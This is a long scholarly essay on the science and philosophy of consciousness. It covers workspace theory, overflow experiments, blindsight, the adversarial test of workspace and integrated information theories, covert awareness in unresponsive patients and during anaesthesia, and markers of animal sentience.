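Someone who notices a wasp on the rim of a glass can put the glass down, warn a friend, wonder how to get rid of the wasp and remember it later. According to the theory, specialised visual systems start to analyse the wasp's shape, colour and movement before the person is conscious of it. Neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, link these visual systems to the systems for speech, memory and planning. If the signal is strong enough and the person is paying attention, these neurons amplify it and send it back to the visual areas, which strengthen it further. The activity suddenly begins to sustain itself, which the theory's supporters call ignition, and all the connected systems can then use the information.

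Dehaene (2026), in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture at the Collège de France, calls consciousness "a functional property" and borrows Dennett's comparison of it to "fame in the brain". Someone known to millions of people is already famous, because fame is being widely known. Dehaene thinks that information broadcast in the brain is likewise already conscious.

The brain can do a lot of processing without ignition. In 1998 Dehaene and colleagues asked people to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 5 by pressing a button with the left or right hand. Just before each number, they flashed another one between masking images, so briefly that people could barely tell whether it had been there. When the two numbers required different hands, people responded more slowly, and recordings showed that their brains had started to prepare the wrong movement. Their brains had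 apparently identified the hidden number, compared it with 5 and begun to act on the result.

In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene looked for what changes when people do see the number. They flashed a digit for about 16 milliseconds and followed it with a mask of letters after a delay that varied from trial to trial. People usually missed the digit unless the delay was longer than about 50 milliseconds. During the first quarter of a second, activity in visual areas increased steadily with the delay. After about 270 milliseconds, a response spread across frontal, parietal and temporal areas. This response stayed small at short delays and rose steeply at around the delay where people began to report seeing the digit.

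All-or-nothing ignition would produce this steep rise. But people who have to report a digit they see must also hold it in mind and choose an answer, and the late response could come from those tasks rather than from seeing the digit.

### A colour area cut off from the brain

In 2011 the psychologist Michael Cohen and Dennett argued that scientists could never find an experience that had no functions. They imagined a patient whose surgeon has cut every connection from the brain's colour areas to the rest of the brain but left those areas working normally. The patient looks at a red apple and says he sees no colour. A researcher who thinks activity in the colour areas is enough for experience would have to tell him that he is experiencing red without knowing it. Nothing he says, does, remembers or feels inclined to do could support this claim. Cohen and Dennett concluded that theories that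 allow such experiences are outside science.

Their argument shows that nobody could confirm the experience, but the patient could still have it. A researcher might infer it from a neural marker of the kind Block and Lamme propose. There is good reason to doubt that inference, because researchers could find such a marker only by trusting what people said about their experience, and would then be using the marker to overrule someone who was sincere and thinking clearly.

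Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, would also classify the patient's colour processing as unconscious. They think Block was wrong to treat phenomenal and access consciousness as two types. In their view, conscious experience requires both that the brain organise information in a way that could give it a felt quality and that other brain systems have access to that information. They leave open whether a machine with all the functions of consciousness would be conscious, so their view isn't functionalism.

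Block can accept that the patient is unlikely to have hidden experience. Block's best-known evidence comes from people with intact brains who could report any part of what they saw, but not all of it at once.

### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only about four of them, though they often said they had seen more. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters had vanished to tell people which row to report. They named about three of the four letters in that row, whichever row it was. Since they could not know in advance which row he would choose, they must have had similar information about all three:

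- letters that people could name from the whole display ≈ 4
- share of the letters in a cued row that they could name ≈ 76%
- letters still available when the tone sounded ≈ 76% of 12 ≈ 9

When the tone came a second late, the advantage had almost gone.

Block thinks people consciously saw all or nearly all of the letters as particular shapes, but could move only about four into the working memory needed to name them. Experience would then contain more than a person can access at one time, a claim known as overflow. Block points to a similar result from 2003, when Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme showed people eight rectangles, blanked the screen, and asked whether one had changed when the display returned. People could normally keep track of about four, but they could keep track of nearly all eight if a marker pointed to the place they would be asked about while the screen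 was blank, even more than a second after the rectangles had gone.

Workspace theorists instead think people consciously saw that there were letters everywhere, but saw the exact shapes of only a few. On their view, the brain briefly kept unconscious information about the others, and the tone determined which of it became conscious. This explains the numbers just as well as Block's account, so the numbers alone are not evidence of overflow. To argue for overflow, Block also needs people's statements that they saw all the letters.

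Two later experiments give some reason to treat those statements with caution. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider put false letters in the rows that people did not have to report. People still had the impression that the display contained only real letters, apparently because their brains had filled in the details. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues showed people a faint striped patch and drew their attention to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared. The late cue made people better at judging the direction of the stripes and more likely to say they had seen them. So a cue can affect whether people report seeing something that is already gone, as the workspace account of Sperling's tone requires.

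Block could reply that people saw the exact shapes of the false letters but did not recognise them as false, and that the late cue in Sergent's experiment strengthened an experience that had already begun. Neither experiment rules out these possibilities. But the experiments do show that someone who says "I saw all the letters" may be describing a general impression, and workspace theorists need only that possibility to answer Block's argument.

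In *Perceptual Consciousness and Cognitive Access from the Perspective of Capacity-Unlimited Working Memory*, Gross questions the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that access is limited to a few items. Some researchers now think that working memory can hold many items but holds each less precisely as their number grows. If so, people might have access to all twelve letters, but too imprecisely to name most of them. The tone would help by letting them concentrate on one row. Experience could then be as rich as Block believes without exceeding what people can access.

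Mudrik and colleagues likewise distinguish access from report. They argue that experience can contain more than a person can put into words, because speech and memory have their own limits, but not more than the person has access to. They would accept both a participant's failure to name eight letters and her insistence that the display looked rich, and try to explain them together. This is sensible, but it makes overflow impossible by definition, so someone who agrees with Block will say that they have settled the question by choosing what to call conscious.

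### Seeing without reporting

If the late, widespread response helps people to report what they see, it should shrink when they have nothing to report. Researchers have tested this by showing people clearly visible things and giving them some other task, or none. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed a different image to each eye, which makes people see one image for a few seconds and then the other. They inferred which image a person was seeing from reflexive eye movements and changes in pupil size, so people didn't have to press a button to report it. Frontal activity was much weaker when people didn't report the changes than when they did.

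Cohen, Dennett's co-author, ran another such test with Kevin Ortego, Michael Pitts and others in 2020. They used masks to control whether people could see pictures, as Del Cul and colleagues had done with digits. When people reported what they saw, the visible pictures produced a large electrical wave called the P3b, which workspace theorists had treated as a sign of consciousness. When people did not have to report, the wave disappeared, though the pictures were just as easy to see. The P3b therefore seems to reflect what people do with a picture after seeing it.

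Sergent and colleagues found the same sudden change in the brain's response in a similar test in 2021, when they played vowels hidden in noise. After about 250 milliseconds, the response to a vowel near the threshold of hearing tended to be either strong or weak, even when people weren't asked to report anything. Mudrik and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that the prefrontal cortex is much less active when people don't report, but that parts of it, such as the inferior frontal cortex, usually remain linked to conscious seeing. They think workspace theorists should give up the claim that consciousness needs activity across the whole brain, and their opponents the claim that sensory areas are enough.

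Block has objected that people who report nothing may still think about what they see, so some of the remaining frontal activity could come from those thoughts. These experiments also cannot show that anyone had an experience without access, since people quietly looking at a picture could have described it at any moment.

### Weak signals

Researchers have also tried to find out what awareness of a thing allows a person to do with it. They usually compare trials on which people saw something with trials on which they did not. But experimenters generally make a thing invisible by showing it more faintly or briefly, which also gives the brain less information about it.

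Suppose people can tell whether an arrow points left or right 90 per cent of the time when they see it and 60 per cent of the time when they don't. A researcher then shows two arrows and asks whether they point the same way. If errors on the two arrows are independent, people will be right when they have judged both arrows correctly or both incorrectly:

- correct comparisons when people see the arrows = 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%
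- correct comparisons when they do not = 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The calculation includes only a weaker signal, even though comparing two things seems to require being conscious of both.

Thorat and Chopra therefore looked for studies that separated awareness from the amount of information, and found few. One study that did not meet their standard involved GY, a man with blindsight who had lost most of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. In 2008 Persaud and Cowey asked him to name the location *opposite* a striped patch. He could do this in his normal field of vision, but in his blind field he tended to name the patch's actual location. This seems to show that people can override only information they are conscious of. However, when GY was asked where the patch was, he was right 95 per cent of the time in his normal field and 64 per cent in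 his blind field, so he may have failed to follow the rule in his blind field because he had poorer information there.

In 2011 Persaud and colleagues made the comparison fairer. GY had to say whether vertical stripes were above or below horizontal ones. The researchers made the stripes much fainter in his normal field until he did about equally well in both. He then decided whether to bet money on his answer or on the toss of a coin:

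| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which he reported seeing the stripes (tested separately) | 43% | 3% |
| Correlation between betting on an answer and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

GY bet on his own answer about two-thirds of the time in both visual fields, so he wasn't simply less confident about what he could not see. His bets distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones better in the normal field. This suggests that awareness goes with a better ability to judge one's own accuracy, though the evidence comes from one man with a brain injury.

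### Is blindsight really blind?

The comparison is harder to interpret if GY did have some conscious vision in his blind field. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that people with blindsight see consciously but very poorly, and deny seeing because their experience is so unlike ordinary sight. They would then resemble the cautious observer who has faint glimpses and calls them guesses. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues gave a patient known as GR a four-point scale that included "weak glimpse", instead of a choice between seen and not seen. GR's accuracy in the damaged part of the visual field rose with these ratings, and little sign of unconscious vision remained.

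Caution does not seem to explain everything about GY. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey compared his ability to say whether a pattern was present with his ability to say which of two intervals contained it. Signal detection theory can correct both scores for caution, and in people with normal sight the corrected scores agree. GY's corrected score was higher when he had to choose between intervals. This counts against the idea that he was merely reluctant to say yes. It does not refute Phillips, because the gap could also arise if GY's threshold for saying yes varied from trial to trial.

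If Phillips is right, Persaud and colleagues compared clear vision with degraded conscious vision rather than with unconscious processing. Their result would still be interesting because it would link the quality of a person's experience to how well they can judge their own accuracy.

In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham matched accuracy in people with undamaged brains. They flashed a square or a diamond, then a mask that surrounded the shape. This kind of mask interferes most at a medium delay, so they could choose a shorter and a longer delay at which people identified the shape equally well. At the longer delay, people more often said they had seen the shape, and part of their left prefrontal cortex was more active. People seemed to be more aware of the shape even though they had the same information about it.

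But people would give the same answers if they were just more cautious at the shorter delay. Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the shape and mask look different at the two delays, so people may use different standards for saying they saw the shape. Thorat and Chopra add that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal information inside the brain. A matched design rules out the simplest explanation based on weak signals, but others remain.

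### What awareness seems to change

Thorat and Chopra find that awareness is most clearly linked to the control of attention. In one experiment, for example, barely detectable moving dots distracted people more than obvious ones did. Thorat and Chopra are less sure that awareness is linked to judging one's own accuracy, because the evidence comes mainly from the blindsight patient GY.

People also seem to handle their own mistakes differently when they notice them. In 2007 Klein and colleagues told people to look away from a target that appeared at the side of a screen. When people looked at it by mistake, they corrected themselves immediately more often if they did not notice the error, but did better on the next trial if they noticed it. However, the noticed errors involved larger eye movements, so people may have learned more from these errors because their brains had more information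 about them.

At least one simple function, binding visual features together, seems to work without awareness. In 2015 Keizer and colleagues showed people two striped patches in turn and asked only about the direction of the stripes in the second. People responded more slowly if the second patch repeated either the location or the stripe direction of the first but not both, which suggests that the brain had stored the two features together. The delay was 8.6 milliseconds when people could see the first patch and 5.8 when a mask hid it, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that some binding happens without awareness, but with effects this small, the study could have missed a modest contribution from awareness.

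This pattern broadly fits workspace theory. A system that broadcasts information widely should help a person redirect attention and check an answer, while briefly linking a patch's location to its stripes might need only the visual cortex. But fair tests have tied few functions to conscious seeing, and if consciousness is availability to many systems, as the theory holds, such tests should eventually find many more.

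### Two theories on trial

The joint test of workspace theory and integrated information theory, which Owen and Goodale use as an example, examined where and when the brain carries the contents of experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had brain scans, 102 had recordings of the magnetic fields around their heads, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

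Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, all easy to see, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each part of the experiment, they watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers separate seeing a picture from using it for the task.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
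|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers find information about the picture? | Predicted it in the prefrontal cortex. They found the picture's category there, but not its identity, and little or no sign of its orientation. | Predicted it mainly at the back of the brain. They found category and orientation there, and adding prefrontal activity did not help. |
| How long does the activity last? | Predicted bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and disappears. They found only the burst at the start. | Predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture lasts. They found this for category but not for orientation. |
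| Which areas work in step? | Predicted a brief link between visual and prefrontal areas. The agreed measure did not support this, but another measure did. | Predicted a lasting link among visual areas. They found only brief ones. |

The missing burst is the most serious problem for workspace theory. When a picture gives way to a blank screen, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared, although many responded when it appeared. A less restricted search found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than the theory predicted. People may have had no reason to pay attention to the blank screen, as a defender could say, but the theory's supporters had accepted the prediction before they saw the results.

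Integrated information theory identifies an experience with how the parts of a system affect one another, so the main problem for it is the absence of the predicted link among visual areas. However, only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that this prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain but could not directly test the theories' central ideas. Workspace theorists might propose that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts categories, such as "face", while other areas supply the details. The experiment also did not compare seen with unseen pictures, so it cannot show what distinguishes seeing a picture from missing it. However, the prefrontal activity measured by these methods did not carry information about everything people saw.

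In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers that within 25 years neuroscientists would discover how the brain produces consciousness. Scientific American reports that Koch conceded when the researchers presented their first results in 2023. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel test in monkeys and mice.

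### Is there a stream to explain?

The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who both worked on the joint test, question the common belief that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with its uneven rhythms and offbeat notes, and blame the idea of a stream for the field's present impasse.

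The idea has earlier defenders. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *There is no stream of consciousness*, points out that anyone who believes in the stream probably also believes that it has definite contents at every moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne had argued in the early 1990s that the known timing of events in the brain doesn't support this picture. In one experiment they discussed, a red dot flashes and then a green dot flashes a short distance away. People see a single dot move across and turn green on the way, although the brain has no information about the green dot until it appears. Perhaps people see two separate dots and their memory is then altered, or perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has combined the flashes into one moving dot. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that there is no fact about which of these happens, because both predict the same reports and behaviour.

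If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there may also be no fact about whether Sperling's participants were conscious of a particular letter before the tone sounded, and the question of overflow would then have no answer. Block would say that there must be a fact about how the display looked to the person at that moment, even if no experiment can discover it. Workspace theorists can give a more definite answer than Dennett and Kinsbourne would allow, because ignition marks a moment at which information becomes widely available in the brain.

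Giving up the idea that experience is a continuous stream might also help workspace theory explain the missing burst of brain activity. If people do not experience every change in front of them, perhaps they did not experience the disappearance of an unimportant picture. But if theorists can explain any missing brain response by saying that the experience was missing too, their theory will be very hard to refute. Fallon and Pitts's proposal therefore needs an independent way to tell when experience has gaps.

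### Stating the results without the word

Researchers could state almost all of these findings without the word "consciousness" by naming what they measured, as Irvine recommends. For example, they could say that GY reported the stripes far more often in one field than in the other, although accuracy was similar in both.

Explaining why some of the findings matter is harder without the word "conscious". Prefrontal activity that carries no information about a face's orientation is a problem for workspace theory only because participants were conscious of the orientation. A discourse eliminativist could say instead that participants would have reported the orientation if asked. That substitute works here and in the experiments without report, where researchers assume that people could have described the pictures they were looking at.

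Descriptions of what people would report cannot replace talk of consciousness in the debate about overflow, because they cannot express what is in dispute. Block and the workspace theorists agree about which letters people can name, with and without the tone, but disagree about whether people experience the other letters before it sounds. Scientists who gave up the word "consciousness" because they thought this question had no answer would be siding with Dennett on a point that Sperling's experiments have left open.

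## Whether medicine and animal research can do without the word

Doctors and regulators use the word "consciousness" to decide what to do as well as to describe results. One way to test whether they need it is to rewrite a finding in functional terms, without "conscious", "aware" or "feels", and ask what a doctor, a patient or a regulator would lose. A narrow rewrite names only what someone measured, as Irvine recommends, while a broad one describes the functional state that the measurement is evidence of.

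### Imagining a game of tennis

In 2006 Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a young woman in a vegetative state, awake at times but showing no sign of awareness. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. In a later study, five of 54 patients could do such tasks. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about their own life.

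*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 patients from six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside. Within a week of that examination, they also gave the patient tasks such as imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded brain activity with a scanner (fMRI), electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both. The patients had to keep up each task for minutes, which makes a chance response less likely. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 responded on at least one brain test, including 28 of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state.

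| Brain tests the patient had | Responded, among patients who did not visibly follow commands | Responded, among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| Total | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Patients who had both tests had two chances to respond, but if the tests were independent, that alone would raise the rate only to about 29 per cent. Differences between centres may explain some of the remaining increase, since the share of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The patients were not a random sample, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for all such patients.

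The last column shows how little a negative result means, because most patients who followed commands at the bedside failed the brain tests. If the tests missed hidden responses equally often, the true number would be much higher:

- patients able to follow commands without showing it = 60 ÷ 0.384 ≈ 156 of 241

This is only an illustration, because a patient who can squeeze a hand once may be unable to imagine tennis for several minutes. The two brain tests also agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate or that the tests may measure different things. Either way, a doctor should record which test a patient passed.

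The phrase "follows commands on a brain test but not at the bedside" describes the result completely. It is clearer than the usual vocabulary and avoids two apparent contradictions. Bodien and colleagues classify coma and the vegetative state as unconscious, but report that a fifth of the patients in this category could follow commands. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, writes that 15 to 30 per cent of patients with hidden responses "will not regain consciousness at all", which presumably means that they never respond outwardly.

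Specialists nevertheless prefer a name that mentions awareness. Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 specialists, of whom 75 completed both rounds. At the end, 87 per cent agreed with the name "covert awareness" and 73 per cent with "cognitive motor dissociation", the term Bodien and colleagues use. But the definition they accepted for covert awareness is functional. It describes patients who cannot communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands or communicate "by modulating their own neural activity". One objection to "cognitive motor dissociation" was that it implies intact cognition, which is also a concern about function. The vote is therefore evidence of which label specialists find helpful, but not evidence that the definition leaves something out.

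### "Can she hear me?"

Hawkins, a palliative-care specialist, says that families most often ask whether the patient can hear them, is in pain or is suffering. The discovery of hidden responses to commands changed care partly for reasons unrelated to these questions. In one study, unresponsive patients who had such responses were more than four times as likely as those who did not to be able, a year later, to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. A family deciding whether to continue life support could use this information as they would use a blood test result. Patients who can answer yes or no may also be able to express some of their wishes, although few could discuss a treatment well enough to give informed consent.

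The other reason concerns the patient's present state. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed doctors to disconnect Karen Ann Quinlan's ventilator, partly because a neurologist had testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. In 1994 a task force of American medical societies called patients like her "unaware and insensate". The scans undermined the assumption that nothing a doctor or relative did could matter to such a patient while in that state. Highfield reports Owen and Goodale's view that the scans transformed the ethical debate about withdrawing care.

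The narrow rewriting fails here. A doctor can't use "no response to commands on EEG" to decide whether to give morphine, because a person could be in severe pain and unable to imagine playing tennis on command. Hawkins describes a patient who failed a similar test, later recovered and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins therefore wants doctors to presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and to consider pain relief even for those who fail every test. However, strong painkillers can reduce the alertness that patients need for rehabilitation.

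A broader functional description gives the doctor the same reason for caution, because the patient may be in the state that injury usually causes and that makes people want relief, which for a functionalist is pain. The families' questions don't contain the word "consciousness" either, so a doctor could talk about pain without using it.

Hearing is harder to describe in functional terms. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from those whose brains process language without any evidence that they do so consciously. A doctor could truthfully tell the mother of a patient in the second group that her daughter's brain responds to speech, but the mother wants to know whether her daughter hears her. It would come closer to ask whether the daughter recognises the voice, whether it calms her, and whether she could remember it. Someone who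 thinks experience is more than function will say that even a yes to all three leaves the mother's question open, but could not suggest another test for the doctor to carry out.

### Squeezing a hand during surgery

Most surgical patients can talk afterwards, but they may have forgotten what they experienced during the operation. Many also receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they cannot signal while it is happening. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* describes the isolated forearm technique, which an anaesthetist named Tunstall introduced in the 1970s. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one of the patient's arms to keep the drug out of that forearm. The patient can then squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked.

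A surprising number do. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites an analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35 per cent) responded at some point. The rate was 20 per cent while the anaesthetic was taking effect and 31 per cent once it was established. Another study, cited in *General Anesthesia*, found a rate of only 5 per cent just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube, though it was higher in younger patients. Very few people remember anything. *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* puts explicit recall at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of operations. For every 1,000 patients, this gives:

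- patients who respond to a command = 50 to 350, depending on the study
- patients who later remember being aware = 1 or 2

The figures come from different groups of patients, but the difference is so large that questioning patients afterwards must miss nearly all of those who could have responded.

The word "awareness" makes this harder to explain, because anaesthetists often use it to include later recall. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* therefore says that nobody can establish awareness until after the operation. By that definition, a patient who squeezed a hand on request but later forgot it would not count as a case of awareness. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* separates consciousness (experience of any kind), connectedness (experience of one's surroundings) and responsiveness (behaviour). A patient who dreams during surgery is conscious but disconnected. A paralysed patient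 who hears the surgeon is conscious and connected but cannot respond. Either patient may later forget everything, so memory has to be treated separately.

A squeeze shows that the patient understood a request and acted on it, but not that the operation hurts. Patients in these studies do not spontaneously move the free hand as if to raise an alarm. Perhaps they are comfortable, or perhaps the drugs leave them able to obey a request but not to act unprompted. Brain monitors do not settle the question. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* points out that some monitors have failed to detect patients who could respond, and even people who had received the paralysing drug but no anaesthetic.

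For reporting research, then, "responded" and "remembered" are better than "was aware". But if a patient asks before an operation, "Will I feel it?", the answer "You will lie still and remember nothing" should not reassure her. That answer could be true of a drug that prevented pain or of one that only paralysed her and erased her memory, and she has a strong reason to want the first. Records of movement and recall would be the same for both drugs. Similarly, a test of avoidance may not distinguish an anxiety drug that relieves fear from one that only changes behaviour.

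A broader functional account can distinguish the two drugs. On the second drug, but not the first, the patient would spend the operation in a state that she desperately wanted to end and that would make her scream if her muscles worked. The anaesthetist can therefore explain what matters in functional terms, but only by describing a state that the patient may never show or remember. It's much quicker to say that one drug stops the pain.

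### Crabs, bees and worms

Researchers cannot ask a crab whether it is in pain, so they look for markers of sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) examine one such marker, how animals weigh a reward against a risk of harm.

Robert Elwood and colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave, but it took a higher voltage to drive them out if the shell was a good one or they could smell a predator. Shocked crabs also tended the wound and inspected the shell, and for the next 24 hours they moved to another one more readily. Bumblebees were given a choice between a feeder on an unpleasantly hot surface and one at room temperature. They avoided the heat when the feeders held equally sweet liquid,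 but most accepted it for a much sweeter reward. They chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned. When researchers emptied the feeders, ten bees still chose in the same pattern.

These results refute the old idea that such animals are reflex machines, but a trade-off can be very simple. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach the smell of food. It is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier weaker or the worm hungry. In some cases two sensory neurons and one further neuron are enough to make the decision, by adding up signals for and against. With invented numbers:

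- signal to go forward = smell − (sensitivity to harm × strength of barrier)
- well-fed worm = 6 − (2 × 4) = −2, so it turns back
- hungry worm = 6 − (1 × 4) = 2, so it crosses

Brown and Birch leave open the possibility that the worm has feelings. But they think a trade-off is better evidence of sentience if the animal draws on memory and several senses and represents things in the world, as crabs seem to when they judge a shell. They find none of these features in the worm's trade-off, but they count the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees as some evidence of sentience, though far from conclusive. Pain makes trade-offs harder still to interpret, because it often disrupts careful decisions in people.

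### What the markers are supposed to indicate

Brown and Birch wrote for a collection on why consciousness evolved. Its editors, Fitch, Allen and Roskies, argue in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) that if consciousness does something useful, researchers can find out which species do that thing, even species whose brains are unlike ours. They also argue against the possibility of zombies, creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. They reason that if feeling does something that nothing else can do, a creature without it would behave differently. They acknowledge that a defender of zombies could object that this assumes the point in dispute.

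The contributors disagree about which function to look for, and partly for that reason about which animals are conscious:

| Contributors | What they emphasise | Animals they include |
|---|---|---|
| Jablonka and Ginsburg | Very flexible learning that combines several senses, memory and value | All vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses |
| Humphrey | Inner responses that make sensations matter to the animal | Birds and mammals |
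| Klein and Barron | A common scale of value for choosing between actions | Insects as well as vertebrates |
| LeDoux | Brain anatomy similar to that of people, who can report experience | Possibly other mammals, in a limited form; he declines to speculate about the rest |

A regulator could confirm that bees learn flexibly and still not know which of the competing tests for consciousness to use. *Consciousness at sea*, in the same collection, discusses this measurement problem. Observing more behaviour will not solve it unless researchers can also learn which behaviours go with conscious experience.

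Probability makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a regulator thinks a species is as likely as not to be sentient, and that 90 per cent of sentient species but also 60 per cent of non-sentient ones make a certain trade-off. Observing the trade-off raises the probability of sentience only a little:

- 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If a more demanding trade-off occurred in 80 per cent of sentient species and 20 per cent of non-sentient ones, the probability would rise to 80 per cent. But nobody knows the real percentages, because finding them would require a reliable list of which species are sentient. Researchers could get some evidence by testing whether people can weigh harms and rewards they are not conscious of, though Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has tried.

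The substitution test is hard to apply to two of the mechanisms that Brown and Birch think might produce a trade-off. In one, an animal learns habits from rewards and punishments that it feels, and in the other, from an unconscious reward signal. Without words for feeling, the two descriptions are the same. A functionalist must either find a further functional difference, perhaps in how the signal affects attention and memory, or accept that there is only one mechanism. A realist about feeling will say that the difference between them is what the research is meant to discover.

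### Caring about desires instead

Regulators care which animals are sentient. Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government in 2021, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers these animals as well as vertebrates. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that moral concern should not depend on sentience. He thinks if the mind is physical, people's own experiences are not what they seem, or do not exist in the way people suppose. That undermines their certainty that pain is bad because of how it feels. There may also be no fact about whether a very different brain has whatever "consciousness" refers to in ours.

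Kammerer suggests basing moral concern on desires. An animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it doesn't stop. Desires can be defined by what they do, so researchers can study them by ordinary methods. On this view, the voltage a crab will bear to keep its shell in Elwood's experiments helps to measure how much the crab wants the shell and how much it wants the shocks to end. Those desires matter in themselves, so the experiments are no longer indirect evidence of a hidden feeling.

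A realist will answer that such behaviour matters only because it indicates feeling. Kammerer illustrates the intuition behind this reply with an anaesthetised patient whose brain still enters states resembling pain but who feels nothing. Most people would find this curious but not worrying. Kammerer could say that the anaesthetic had also removed the desire for the states to stop. The disagreement is therefore about cases where that desire persists without any feeling. A realist would say that no one was harmed, while on Kammerer's view someone's desire would still be frustrated.

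The worm may be such a case. Kammerer mentions the view that even bacteria have desires of the most basic kind, and he wants ethics to recognise degrees of desire instead of drawing a sharp line between creatures that matter and those that do not. A regulator would then need a reason to give a crab's desires more weight than a worm's. One reason might be that the crab's desires are more sophisticated because they involve memory and a richer picture of the world, but people would have to agree that sophistication is what counts.

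Kammerer admits that giving up sentience has a drawback. People care about animals' pain partly because they think they know from their own pain how bad it is, and they can't rely on that if introspection is as misleading as he believes. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against him, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Frankish is also an illusionist but would keep the idea that consciousness has moral value. He thinks illusionism changes only the account of what consciousness is and why it matters, and he expects it to lead people to care about more creatures.

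A regulator could try to avoid the dispute by replacing "sentient" in the law with the markers themselves, so that any animal that tends its wounds and weighs harm against reward is protected. This would work until someone discovered that another species met the criteria. When nematodes were found to make trade-offs, Brown and Birch treated this as a reason to refine the marker, because they wanted it to indicate feeling. If the law were meant to protect animals simply because they make trade-offs, the same discovery would have been a reason to protect nematodes.
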